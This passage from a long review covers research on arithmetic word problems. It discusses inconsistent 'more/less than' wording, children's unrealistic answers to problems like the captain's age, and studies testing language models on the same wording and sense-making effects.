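The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A person who rereads a problem before declaring it unsolvable is already in the second phase by Strohmaier's definition, and Roth's measurements don't show when people recognised that a problem had no solution. The tasks also differed. A practised adult can hardly help seeing a sum in 72 and 26, whereas nobody starts solving a problem about exponential growth automatically. Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that the process probably varies with the problem and the solver.

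Another of their results complicates the other half of Hegarty's contrast, the idea that looking at words is a sign of modelling. Harder numbers also made students look at the story for an extra second, including parts they didn't need for the calculation. The researchers favour the explanation that students hold the story and the numbers in one mental representation, but they also mention that students may let their eyes wander over the screen while doing sums in their heads. If so, some of the time that researchers have counted as attention to the situation was spent on arithmetic.

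### Cause, symptom and the rival explanations

All of the studies that compare strong and weak solvers group them by their own errors. Hegarty, Mayer and Monk defined unsuccessful solvers as those who made errors on inconsistent problems, so that group's errors can't count as evidence. The evidence has to come from the eye movements and the memory test. Van der Schoot and colleagues formed their groups using the same eight problems they later analysed, and dropped the 20 children in the middle. They acknowledge that this selection produced the overall gap between the groups. But they seem right to argue that it didn't have to produce the particular pattern they found, in which "less than" impaired one group's performance so much.

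Even a real difference in method between weak and strong solvers would not show that the method causes the errors. Weak solvers may make errors because they go straight to the numbers. But a child who has read the sentence about Aldi and Boni three times without understanding it may go to the numbers because there is nothing else left to try. In that case, the shortcut would be a symptom of the difficulty, and telling the child not to use it would do little good.

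Some of the difficulty may also come from how experimenters word the problems. In the Dutch study, the consistent sentence named both shops, but the inconsistent one began with "This is", so the solver had to work out that "this" meant the price at Aldi before dealing with "more" or "less". A child confused by the pronoun would therefore be counted as misled by the keyword. The sentences about Alice and Bob avoid this problem because both versions name both people. The pronoun can't explain all of the difficulty, though, because the inconsistent "more than" problems also used it, and the weaker group made hardly any more errors on those than on the consistent ones.

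Reading skill is the rival explanation with the most support. The stronger Dutch children scored much higher on a standard reading test. When van der Schoot and colleagues adjusted for those scores, the difference between the groups in how they handled "less than" disappeared in both errors and eye movements, though it had been only borderline significant to begin with, at least for errors. McKeegan (1995), in *Comprehension of mathematical word problems*, also traced many students' mistakes to misreading or not understanding the language of the questions. Among the students in Strohmaier's experiment, higher scores on a language test were associated with more correct answers, even after adjusting for arithmetic skill.

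The result points to reading skill, but situation models may also matter. The Dutch test measures general reading comprehension, and its questions draw on the reader's representation of the situation as well as of the text. A child who is good at building situation models should therefore do well on it, so adjusting for the scores removes some of the ability that Hegarty and colleagues consider important. The result is evidence against the idea that weaker solvers read as well as anyone and have merely picked up a bad habit in mathematics lessons.

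The evidence on working memory is mixed. The stronger children could repeat longer strings of digits, and the difference was large. But adjusting for this difference did not reduce the effect of "less than", and van der Schoot and colleagues concluded that working memory plays no part in turning such sentences around. Bestgen's experiment suggests that it does, and deserves more weight because changing the load on a person's working memory is a more direct test than comparing people who differ in many other ways.

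### Training studies

Training studies are the best way to test whether poor representation of the relation causes reversal errors or only accompanies them. If teaching people to represent the relation reduces their errors while their reading skill and working memory stay about the same, poor representation was part of the cause.

Lewis (1989) tried this in *Training Students to Represent Arithmetic Word Problems*. University students learned to draw a comparison problem on a number line. For the inconsistent wine problem, the method goes roughly as follows:

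1. Draw a line and mark Aldi's price, 7 euros, in the middle.
2. Put Boni on one side as a guess, say to the right, where the higher prices are.
3. Check the guess against the text. Aldi charges 2 euros more than Boni, so Boni can't be to the right. Move it to the left.
4. Read the operation off the drawing. Boni is to the left of Aldi, so its price is lower, and the solver subtracts.

Students who learned the diagram improved more than students who didn't. The method makes the solver decide which price is higher before choosing an operation, a decision that direct translation skips. It doesn't teach arithmetic or vocabulary, so the improvement is good evidence that skipping this decision, or getting it wrong, produces many reversal errors. It is weaker evidence about what the students did before the training, because the third step would also correct a solver who had built a model but reversed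 the shops.

Ng and Lee (2009) cite Lewis's study and work on children for the broader conclusion that success depends more on representing the problem and identifying the right computation than on skill in carrying it out. This is reasonable for comparison problems with small numbers, but it doesn't hold for every word problem. In Strohmaier's experiment, changing only the numbers lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 57%.

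Schema-based teaching applies a similar idea to several types of problem. Students learn to recognise a problem's type, such as a comparison, and to fill in a diagram for that type before they calculate. Xin, Jitendra and Deatline-Buchman (2005) compared this with more general problem-solving instruction among 22 middle school students who had learning disabilities or were at risk of failing mathematics. The students who learned the schemas did better on tests given immediately after the teaching and later, and on a test with new kinds of problem. Both groups received time and attention, so extra practice alone can't easily explain the result. But the size of the benefit is uncertain with only 22 students, and the schema group learned to classify problems as well as to represent them.

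Changing the text can help without any training. Van der Schoot and colleagues cite three experiments in which children solved more problems after researchers reworded them to make the relations between the quantities clearer. Because the calculation stays the same, the improvement must come from how children get from the text to an operation. Rewording makes a problem both easier to read and easier to model, so these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

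The case against teaching keywords is mostly indirect. Diagrams and schemas help, keywords suggest the wrong operation in inconsistent problems, and Strohmaier and colleagues advise against teaching students to discard the story and search for keywords. None of this measures how keyword lessons affect students. A direct test would randomly assign students to lessons on either keywords or diagrams, then give both groups consistent and inconsistent problems. If keyword lessons encourage direct translation, the keyword group should improve on consistent problems and get worse on inconsistent ones. A general rise or fall in scores would be much less informative, since it could come from better teaching or more practice.

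## Reversing the keyword: the wording test applied to language models

Because language models have no eye movements to track, researchers compare their scores on matched problems like those in the human experiments. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, the 2024 study by Opedal and colleagues that supplied the apple problems, used this method to test three things that make word problems harder for children: inconsistent wording, comparisons in place of changes, and arithmetic that requires carrying. The first version, posted in January 2024, tested eight open models, and the final version in June added others such as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still the clearest version of the keyword test for models.

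### Problems that differ in one sentence

The team wrote new problems because models may have seen published ones during training. A program generated them in four steps:

1. It chose a structure. For example, one person owns some objects and buys more, and the problem then compares a second person's amount with the first person's.
2. It filled in names, objects and numbers. This produced a list of logical forms, which are records of what each sentence means, such as "comparison: Natalie, Avery, difference of 16, desks".
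3. It turned each logical form into a sentence with a handwritten template.
4. It had GPT-3.5 Turbo, another OpenAI model, correct slips such as "watchs".

In one of the resulting problems, Avery has 15 desks and buys 18, Natalie has 16 fewer desks than Avery, and the question is how many Natalie has. The answer is 33 − 16 = 17. To make the inconsistent version, the program used a different template for the comparison, so the problem now states that Avery has 16 more desks than Natalie. A solver who adds because of the word "more" gets 33 + 16 = 49.

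The two versions have the same situation, calculation and answer, because both sentences express the same logical form. Every problem contained one comparison, with up to two other events before it and up to two after, so solving it took one to five steps. Three of the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and found no faults.

In the fourth step, GPT-3.5 Turbo had instructions to correct the language without changing the mathematics, but it sometimes rewrote an inconsistent sentence as the equivalent consistent one, so the team had to check for these cases and filter them out. Successful human solvers make the same change when they retell inconsistent problems, but this doesn't show that the model makes it when solving one.

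### The paired effect

For each model, the researchers calculated the average difference in accuracy between the two versions over 500 pairs:

effect = (1/500) × Σ (Cᵢ − Iᵢ)

Cᵢ is 1 if the model solved the consistent version of pair i and 0 otherwise, and Iᵢ is defined the same way for the inconsistent version. A pair adds 1 if the model solved only the consistent version, subtracts 1 if it solved only the inconsistent one, and otherwise adds nothing. A positive effect means the model solved more consistent versions than inconsistent ones, as in the consistency effect found in people.

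GPT-4 Turbo solved 452 of 500 consistent problems (90.4%) and 362 of 500 inconsistent ones (72.4%), an effect of 18 percentage points. Across models and prompting methods, 20 of the 23 effects were statistically significant.

Only one sentence changes within a pair, so the wording must have caused the difference, unless it arose by chance. A comparison between strong and weak students isolates the cause less well, because they differ in many ways besides their method. The results also count against the simplest form of direct translation, since a model that always followed the keyword would get almost every inconsistent problem wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo got nearly three-quarters of them right.

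GPT-4 Turbo failed 138 inconsistent problems and 48 consistent ones, so it solved only the consistent version in between 90 and 138 pairs. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of those failures were reversal errors, such as an answer of 49 desks.

### Changes, comparisons and carrying

Opedal and colleagues tested whether language models, like young children, solve problems about giving more easily than problems about comparison. They wrote pairs of problems that required the same calculations, with one problem describing a series of transfers and the other a chain of comparisons.

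Most models did better on transfer problems than on comparison problems. In the first version of the study, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from Mistral, solved 98.2% of the transfer problems and 83.8% of the comparison problems when it wrote out its steps. Two models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not do better on transfers when they wrote out their steps. One showed no clear difference, and Mistral 7B scored 9 percentage points higher on comparisons.

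The researchers took the general result as a sign that some situations make it harder for models to plan a solution, as they do for children. But the comparison problems mixed consistent and inconsistent sentences at random. Each problem had one to five comparisons, so the average problem contained about one and a half inconsistent sentences. In the keyword test, a single inconsistent sentence lowered Mixtral Instruct's score by 13.8 points, and the model scored only 14.4 points lower on comparison problems than on transfer problems. Inconsistent wording could therefore explain most or all of that gap. Testing transfer problems against comparison problems with only consistent sentences would separate the effect of wording from the effect of the situation.

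The carrying test changed only the numbers in a one-step comparison problem and kept the answer the same. For instance, 365 − 142 and 401 − 178 both equal 223, but only the second requires borrowing, the equivalent of carrying in subtraction. Carrying made almost no difference to the models' accuracy. When LLaMA2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, wrote out its steps, it solved 72.4% of the problems without carrying and 71.0% of those with it. It missed more than a quarter of the problems in both cases, so the lack of an effect isn't simply because the problems were too easy.

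People find carrying hard partly because they have to hold a digit in working memory, and models don't have a working memory with the same limits. The result also shows that the models did not share every difficulty that children have. Asking the models to think "as a grade-school child would" made little difference.

### Why writing out the steps widened the gap

The researchers prompted each open model in two ways, asking for either a direct answer or a chain of thought followed by an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems that four of the models solved in the first version of the keyword test.

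| Model | Direct, consistent | Direct, inconsistent | Chain of thought, consistent | Chain of thought, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 9.6 | 4.8 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA2 13B Chat | 16.4 | 11.8 | 67.0 | 28.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 14.2 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 23.4 | 21.8 | 85.4 | 71.6 |

Chain of thought raised scores on both versions, but usually more on the consistent one. For LLaMA2 13B Chat, the gap grew from 4.6 to 38.4 points.

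Some widening of the gap was inevitable, because a model that solves 16% of the consistent problems can't lose more than 16 points when the wording changes. When models had to answer immediately, they failed most of the problems, which took up to five steps, however the comparison was worded. Writing out the steps removed many of those failures, so more of the outcomes depended on the wording of the relational sentence.

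That is only part of the explanation. Chain of thought multiplied LLaMA2 13B Chat's score on consistent problems by about four. If it had multiplied the score on inconsistent problems by the same factor, that score would have risen from 11.8% to about 48%, but it reached only 28.6%. For all eight models in the first version, inconsistent wording eliminated a larger share of correct answers when the models wrote out their steps.

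Lucky guesses may account for some of this. A guess is about as likely to be right on either version, so guessing would reduce the measured effect of wording in the direct condition. Models have less room to guess when they write out a calculation. Opedal and colleagues instead point to earlier research in which chain of thought amplified other biases from the training data. Perhaps a model that writes out a solution is more likely to follow the familiar pattern of putting a plus sign after "more". We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

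GPT-3.5 Turbo, added in the final version, was an exception to the pattern. It is also an awkward test case because the team had used it to correct the wording of the problems. They originally left it out for fear that this would bias the results.

Writing out steps can make misleading information less harmful. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested people and models on statements that put things in order, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog". People were less accurate when the stated order of nine animals was a shuffled version of the real one. Models also had trouble when the stated order reversed the real one, but their accuracy recovered when they reasoned step by step.

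The source of the misleading information may explain the difference. If a model's training data about animals conflicts with the text, the model can still work from the stated comparisons alone. In an inconsistent word problem, the misleading keyword is part of a sentence that the model has to use, so the model can't ignore it in the same way.

### The eight pairs from 1995

The results so far show that models and people are both sensitive to wording, but not whether they are equally sensitive, because the models and the people solved different problems. Opedal and colleagues therefore also tested several models on eight pairs of problems from a 1995 study by Hegarty, Mayer and Monk, the only earlier study whose problems they could obtain.

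With chain of thought, Mixtral Instruct solved all eight consistent problems and five of the inconsistent ones. GPT-4 Turbo solved six consistent and five inconsistent problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering directly, solved five of each. None of the differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising when each problem is worth 12.5 percentage points. Mixtral's gap was about as large as the gap among the students who made the most errors, but its accuracy differed from theirs. Eight pairs are too few to tell whether the similarity in gaps is meaningful, and the models could have seen these problems during training.

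### Equivalent wording and newer models

Models have improved so much that the 2024 scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The five models that Strohmaier and colleagues tested in 2025 did exceptionally well on standard problems. A model that solves nearly everything can't show a large consistency effect, just as most adults don't show one on easy one-step problems.

Models can also score highly on old tests because they have seen the problems before. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests of cognitive bias. The paper suggests that the models may have become better at recognising these problems from their training data. A repeat of the keyword test would therefore need new problems, hard enough that the models fail some of them.

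Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a different task that meets both conditions. Each problem describes a line of people in shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version replaces some sentences with equivalents such as "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles the sentences again, but the line and the correct answer stay the same. Longer lines make the problems harder, and the main test used lines of 4 to 1,024 people.

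The task tests whether a model gets the same relation from both sentences, as a solver with a good situation model should. It doesn't directly test for the keyword shortcut, because it involves no arithmetic and "behind" therefore can't suggest a wrong operation.

For each model, Jiang and Zhai measured the share of pairs with both answers right (R), both wrong (D) and exactly one right (U). Average accuracy is R + U/2. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1's average accuracy was about 73%, but it got both answers right in 56.8% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.7%. With only 4 people, it got both right in 97% of pairs.

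Over all lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original wording and 72.0% on the equivalent one, but it got exactly one version right in about a third of the pairs. It solved only the original in 278 pairs and only the equivalent in 314, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The paired effect in the 2024 study can miss such changes because it detects a bias in favour of one wording. A small effect therefore doesn't mean that a model gives the same answer to both.

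Still, not every changed answer comes from the wording. The models chose their words partly at random, so they could have answered the same question differently on a second attempt. The two versions also differed in sentence order. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the sentences without rewording them, the GPT models' accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points. Rewording every sentence as well lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. Since the question still used "in front of", a solver had to convert between the two phrases, much as in an inconsistent word problem. This comparison is better evidence of an effect of wording than the number of changed answers.

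The effect also varied with the vocabulary. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "no" was correct in half the cases. With these words, it was more accurate on the *equivalent* version, at 83.8%. So its errors came partly from a tendency to answer "yes" that depended on the words, and not only from having to reverse a sentence.

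GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in these tests. More reasoning made a large difference to its successor, GPT-5.4. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for lines of up to 1,024 people.

| Reasoning effort | Original correct | Equivalent correct | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Here, reasoning made the model much less sensitive to wording, whereas chain of thought had widened the gap between wordings in most of the 2024 models. The tasks differ, but overall accuracy probably matters too. Removing other errors can expose an effect of wording in a weak model, while a model that reasons almost perfectly makes too few errors to show much of one.

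GPT-5.4 still failed on some longer problems. At high effort, with 2,048 people in the line, it answered 94.0% of the original versions correctly but only 65.0% of the equivalent ones. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they selected sentences for rewording in these problems, so length may not be the only cause of the failures.

It is also hard to tell exactly what the model failed to do. A solver can answer the question without reconstructing the whole line, because the person at the front appears in only one sentence, which places them in front of somebody. A mistake could therefore come from failing to find that sentence among more than two thousand, or from misreading it. For the same reason, a correct answer doesn't show that the model represented the line.

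### Common wording or similar comprehension

Opedal and colleagues suggest that the consistency effect in models may come from their training text. If people usually write comparisons in the consistent form, a model trains on more examples of it and may learn to associate "more" with addition. In three public datasets, they counted 15 consistent comparison problems and 3 inconsistent ones.

The sample has only 18 problems. If they were a random selection, the true share of inconsistent wording could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. Even at 41%, consistent wording would be more common. A bigger weakness is that the datasets are collections of exercises, and models learn from vastly more text than that. The count also can't show that the imbalance causes the errors.

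The other possibility is that models and people understand the problems in similar ways and so have trouble with the same sentences. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in problems about cause and effect led to similar errors in people and models. Many of the human errors were too consistent to come from guessing or inattention. But shared errors are weak evidence of a shared process, since a model trained on human writing could pick up human errors without solving problems the way people do.

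The two explanations may be parts of a single one. People find consistent sentences easier, so they write more of them, and models learn from what people write. In that case, people's difficulty with inconsistent sentences would be the original cause of the models' difficulty, whether or not models comprehend text as people do.

Opedal and colleagues propose using difficulties that children have and adults don't to tell the explanations apart. Adults write most of the training text, so it is less likely to reflect a difficulty found only in children. The consistency effect is poorly suited to this test because university students show it too.

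Jiang and Zhai also trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on examples of six other relations in both wordings. It reached 100% on the relations it had practised, but on "in front of" and "behind" it gave matching answers no more often than before, about 57% of the time. Practising both wordings evidently helped with the six relations but did not teach the model a general rule for turning a relation around.

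A different method worked better. The researchers rewarded the model for correct answers and for giving matching answers to different versions of a problem. Across twelve relations the model had not practised, matching answers rose from 60.0% to 83.5%. This shows that a model can learn to handle equivalent wordings of relations it hasn't practised, although some answers still didn't match. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't show which is better in general.

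Results with invented words also suggest that accuracy doesn't depend only on how often a model has seen a phrase, and that familiar grammar may matter more than familiar words. The larger Qwen3.5-27B was 87.1% accurate with "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than". It can't have seen "zorbic" often, but it had surely seen many sentences of the form "more … than". With the invented directions "vorpward" and "morpward", accuracy on the equivalent version was only 54.6%, close to guessing, although the text explained that they were opposites.

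Neither explanation settles whether language models build situation models, and Opedal and colleagues make no claim about it. In an appendix, they say the consistency effect could count as an argument against situation models, because a solver with a mental model should be less sensitive to wording. They add that this argument assumes inconsistent wording doesn't make the text much harder to understand. The human evidence gives reason to doubt that assumption, since turning the sentence around seems to take effort even for people who get the answer right.

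The appendix also states the human finding backwards. It says that people who show the consistency effect seem *more* likely to construct a mental model. Hegarty, Mayer and Monk proposed that they are less likely to, and van der Schoot and colleagues summarise their results the same way. A footnote in the 2024 paper itself states the finding correctly. The error doesn't affect the models' scores, but the appendix's argument only makes sense with the correct version.

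## Problems whose obvious calculation makes no sense

Problems with inconsistent wording test whether a solver chooses the right calculation, while problematic problems test whether the solver notices that the obvious calculation doesn't fit the situation. Researchers gave problematic problems to schoolchildren decades before they gave them to language models, and they still disagree about what the children's answers show.

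### The age of the captain

In the most famous of these problems, there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and the question is how old the captain is. Adding the numbers gives an age of 36. *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980), by the primary-school team of a mathematics teaching institute in Grenoble, reports that 76 of 97 pupils (78%) used the numbers to give an age. The pupils were in the second and third years of French primary school, although Strohmaier and colleagues describe them as first and second graders.

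The Grenoble team then gave similar problems to 289 pupils and asked what they thought of them.

| Reaction | Second and third years (171 pupils) | Fourth and fifth years (118 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an age without expressing doubt | 127 (74%) | 23 (19%) |
| Gave an age but expressed doubt | 16 (9%) | 13 (11%) |
| Said that the question had no answer | 20 (12%) | 74 (63%) |
| Other reaction or blank page | 8 (5%) | 8 (7%) |

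The older pupils rejected the questions far more often than the younger ones. However, *Reconceptualising Word Problems as Exercises in Mathematical Modelling* (Verschaffel, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2010) cites a study by Radatz in which the share of children who attempted an answer rose between kindergarten and fourth grade. Perhaps children first learn at school that every problem has an answer and learn the exceptions later, though two separate studies are weak evidence for this.

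Some of the French pupils had thought about their answers. One, asked to find a shepherd's age from 125 sheep and 5 dogs, chose division. The pupil explained that adding gives 130 and subtracting gives 120, which are both too big, but 125 ÷ 5 = 25 would do. Someone following only numbers and keywords would not have compared the results with the ages of real shepherds. However, the pupil gave this explanation after an interviewer had asked about the other operations, so it may be a justification thought of after choosing division.

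In one class of 28, nine pupils refused to calculate a captain's age from 36 sheep, 10 of which fall into the water. The same nine then calculated that a teacher was 28 years old from the 7 rows of 4 tables in the classroom. One of them had complained that the first problem jumped from sheep to a captain, and found the second less silly. These pupils apparently checked whether the things in the story belonged together, but not whether the number of tables could determine the teacher's age.

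### Planks, parties and buses

The captain problem has no answer, so a child can only reject it or answer as if it made sense. Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure (1994) wrote problems that have a sensible answer, but the obvious calculation doesn't give it. In the planks problem, Steve has bought 4 planks of 2.5 metres each, and the question is how many 1-metre planks he can saw from them. The obvious calculation is 4 × 2.5 = 10 metres, which gives 10 planks. But each long plank yields only 2 short ones, with half a metre left over, so Steve gets 4 × 2 = 8. The four leftovers add up to 2 metres, but each is too short to make a 1-metre plank.

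The researchers gave 75 Flemish fifth graders ten problems of this sort, each paired with a standard problem. They counted a reaction as realistic if the child gave a realistic answer or added a realistic comment. A child could therefore answer 10 and still pass by remarking that Steve would have trouble joining the leftovers. The children got nearly all the standard problems right, but De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer report in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World* that only 17% of reactions to the problematic ones were realistic. Researchers in Germany, Japan, Venezuela and several other countries found much the same.

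Two of the ten problems had far better results than the rest, at 49% and 59%. Across these studies, children do best when a division leaves a remainder. For example, if 450 soldiers travel in buses that hold 36, the calculation gives 12.5 buses, but the army needs 13. In another problem, Carl has 5 friends, Georges has 6, and they invite all of them to a joint party. The obvious answer is 11, but Carl and Georges may have friends in common.

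Verschaffel and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in when the child has to think about reality. In the bus problem, the child can do this after calculating, but in the party problem it has to come first. If so, children are better at checking an answer than at building a situation model to calculate from. A simpler explanation is that half a bus looks wrong by itself, while 11 friends and 10 planks look plausible.

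Some problems expect such a subtle answer that failing them shows little about whether a pupil pictured the situation. *A Cross-sectional Analysis of Students’ Answers to a Realistic Word Problem* (Ambrus, Herendiné Kónya and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of 1,346 Hungarian pupils from grades 2 to 10. The version for younger pupils asks how many days a king's valet has served if he earns one gold coin a week and has saved 6. The obvious answer is 6 × 7 = 42. The researchers wanted pupils to consider that payday might fall on any day of the week, which allows anything from 30 to 48 days. Fewer than 5% of pupils in any grade gave a realistic answer. But a person can picture the valet and the coins clearly and still answer 42, because the question seems to invite that simplification.

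In the Hungarian data, there was a small link between realistic answers and mathematical strength. In grades 6 to 10, the 16 pupils who gave a realistic answer had an average mathematics mark of 4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for pupils who showed no sign of doubt.

### Warnings, pictures and a telephone call

Warning children barely helps, which suggests that they don't calculate only because they expect ordinary exercises. In a Japanese study that Verschaffel and colleagues review, 20% of reactions were realistic among children who had received a warning and 15% among those who hadn't, a difference that chance could explain. In a Chinese study, 21% of reactions were realistic when children were warned that some problems were harder than they looked, and 28% were realistic when children were asked to consider the real situation and whether simple arithmetic suited it.

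In *Can visual aids in representational illustrations help pupils*, Dewolf, Van Dooren and Verschaffel (2016) tested 288 pupils aged 9 to 12. They warned all the pupils that some problems were unclear and told them to look closely at the drawings beside the text. For some pupils, the drawing for the planks problem included a waste box with the leftover pieces, and for others an orange marker highlighted the box. Neither addition helped, and only 23.8% of all reactions were realistic.

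The researchers then showed the pupils a realistic and an unrealistic answer to each problem and asked which was better. Pupils preferred the unrealistic one 61% of the time. Since they had seen both answers, failing to think of the realistic one can't explain their choice. They may not have seen why the realistic answer was right, or they may have thought that a mathematics lesson called for the unrealistic one.

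A more realistic task had a much larger effect. In a study by DeFranco and Curcio, 20 sixth graders had to work out how many 40-seat buses 328 people need. The calculation gives 8.2, so the answer is 9, but only two children answered appropriately. Later the same children telephoned to order 5-seat minivans for a class party of 32 children. This time 16 answered appropriately. Thirteen of them ordered 7 vans, and the other three ordered 6 and explained that the last two children could go in another vehicle.

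The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the telephone call wasn't the only change. *Students’ suspension of sense making in problem solving* (Carotenuto, Di Martino and Lemmi, 2021) points out that the numbers were different too. The instructions it quotes for the call also said that the law forbade more than five children in a van, while the bus problem had left children to assume such a rule. Still, the children could evidently interpret a remainder when they had a reason to.

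### Suspension of sense-making and the rules of school exercises

The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld introduced the phrase "suspension of sense-making" in 1991 for pupils' habit of ignoring what they know about the world when they solve school problems. Schoenfeld thought this habit was sensible in a classroom, where calculating an answer earns praise and avoids conflict.

On this reading, pupils often understand the situation but follow the rules of school exercises. De Corte and colleagues list some of these rules: every problem has a solution, the solution is a single number, and you find it by calculating with the numbers in the text, almost certainly all of them. A pupil who believes this has a reason to add the sheep and goats even after noticing that they have nothing to do with the captain.

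Interviews provide the most direct evidence that some pupils set aside what they know when they answer these problems. A 13-year-old who had given unrealistic answers said that she knew the relevant facts but would never use them, because "Math isn't about things like that". Another pupil had thought about the difficulty but calculated anyway, explaining, "I've got to have a solution, haven't I?" German third graders given similar questions about a shepherd or a teacher laughed or looked puzzled, and some asked whether they should write the result down even though it couldn't be right.

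Teachers also seem to reward unrealistic answers. In a study of 332 student teachers, 52% of their own answers to problematic problems were unrealistic. When they marked pupils' work, they scored unrealistic answers as correct in 56% of cases and realistic ones in 47%.

Carotenuto and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of "activation of a different sense making". They gave Italian pupils aged about 11 to 14 a problem about 62 cars and transporters that carry 10 cars each. The possible answers were 6, 7, 6.2 and 10. Of 134 pupils, 32.5% chose 6.2. Of 139 other pupils who were given the problem without the list of answers, only 5.8% answered 6.2. Many of the first group had apparently taken the list as a hint about what kind of answer was expected. One pupil marked both 7 and 6.2 and wrote that the problem had two answers.

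Others did form a situation model, but an unusual one. Some used 6.2 to mean six full transporters and one carrying the last 2 cars. In a German study, a boy wrote "20 1/2 buses" and explained that the last bus was half full, so 21 buses were needed. On a written test, both answers would count as failures to think about reality. However, some children who had added up a shepherd's animals to get his age later explained that he received one on each birthday. It is hard to tell whether they had this in mind when they answered or invented it to defend their answer.

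The explanation based on school rules has two weaknesses. De Corte and colleagues admit that direct evidence that pupils hold these beliefs is scarce and largely anecdotal. And if pupils calculate only because they think every problem must have a neat answer, it is surprising that telling them otherwise helps so little. Supporters reply that years of exercises have made the belief too strong for one warning to undo. That may be true, but it makes the explanation hard to refute, because the explanation then fits the results whether or not a warning works.

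Some unrealistic answers probably come from poor understanding of the situation and others from classroom habit, depending on the child and the problem. Many sixth graders could handle the remainder in a telephone call, so inability can't explain their answers about buses. In the planks problem, though, a child may not think of the leftovers. *The effect of word problem formulation on the realistic reactions*, a recent study of prospective primary school teachers, still names both as possible causes.

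### Four models and 287 problems

Strohmaier and colleagues studied how language models handle these problems in 2025. They first reviewed 213 studies, published between 2022 and 2024, that had tested models on word problems. The studies used 84 problem sets. GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school problems from OpenAI, was the most common and appeared in 146 studies. SVAMP, a set of shorter arithmetic problems, appeared in 64. Both sets consist mostly of standard problems, so they give little information about how models handle problems whose obvious calculation makes no sense.

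The team then tested four OpenAI models on 287 problems. They took 100 from GSM8K, 100 from SVAMP, and 39 from the classic studies of pupils' sense-making. The other 48 came from research and tests in mathematics education, or were based on them. The team sorted the problems into four types.

| Type | Number | Example | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 213 | 36 cookies in 4 equal bags: how many in each? | The calculated one |
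| Contextual | 27 | The planks problem | One that takes the real situation into account |
| Weird | 20 | A third of the last 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two-thirds of those are female: how many is that? | Any answer without a mistake |
| Senseless | 27 | The captain problem | A refusal, or an answer based on a stated change or assumption |

Each model received every problem five times, which produced 1,435 answers per model. The only instruction was "You're solving a mathematical word problem". One researcher read all the answers and sorted them into five categories:

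- *Wrong*: the model used the wrong numbers or operation, or miscalculated.
- *Solved*: it did the obvious calculation without comment.
- *Noticed*: it mentioned that something was odd but did the calculation anyway.
- *Addressed*: it changed the problem or added an assumption to reach a sensible answer.
- *Declined*: it stated that the problem had no meaningful solution.

A second person coded a tenth of the answers independently, and the two agreed well.

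GPT-3.5-turbo solved 86% of standard problems, GPT-4o-mini 96%, GPT-4.1 98% and o3 100%. OpenAI's o3, the only one of the four that the team classed as a reasoning model, made no mistakes in 1,065 attempts. It also solved all 20 problems taken from PISA, an international school test on which 15-year-olds averaged 41%. The team had also rewritten those 20 with new stories in case the models had seen the originals during training, and o3 solved all of these versions.

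The 39 classic problems were harder. The share of acceptable answers was 51.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 56.9% for GPT-4o-mini, 71.8% for GPT-4.1 and 79.5% for o3. No model ever gave an acceptable answer to a problem about how many 1.5-metre pieces of rope must be tied together to stretch between two poles 12 metres apart. Dividing gives 8, but the knots use up some rope, so 8 pieces are too few.

On contextual problems overall, the share of answers that took the situation into account rose from 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85% for o3. The models improved less on senseless problems. All four declined to answer about a third of the time, mostly on problems like the captain's age. The best model, o3, addressed the fault in 21% of its answers and noticed it but carried on in 16%. In another 29% it simply did the calculation, although the paper's discussion gives this figure as 26%.

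The published totals imply that at least about two-thirds of o3's answers to the nine senseless problems from SVAMP were unacceptable, compared with at most about 30% for the 18 classic ones. Researchers had designed the classic problems to be absurd, whereas the team had expected SVAMP to contain only standard problems and found the faulty ones on closer inspection. Someone given a badly written exercise may reasonably answer the question its author seems to have meant. The model should have mentioned the fault, but silently correcting an exercise is different from failing to picture the situation it describes.

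The models were also scored more strictly than the children. The 1994 study counted the obvious answer as a realistic reaction if the pupil also commented on the difficulty, but a model that responded this way to a contextual or senseless problem was marked as failing. Under the children's rule, about 70% of o3's answers to senseless problems would count as acceptable instead of about 54%.

### Whether a calculated answer means direct translation

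Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models "don't make sense of word problems" and in effect translate them directly into solutions. They argue this partly from how models generate text, which doesn't settle whether a model's internal computation represents the situation. The study didn't examine that computation.

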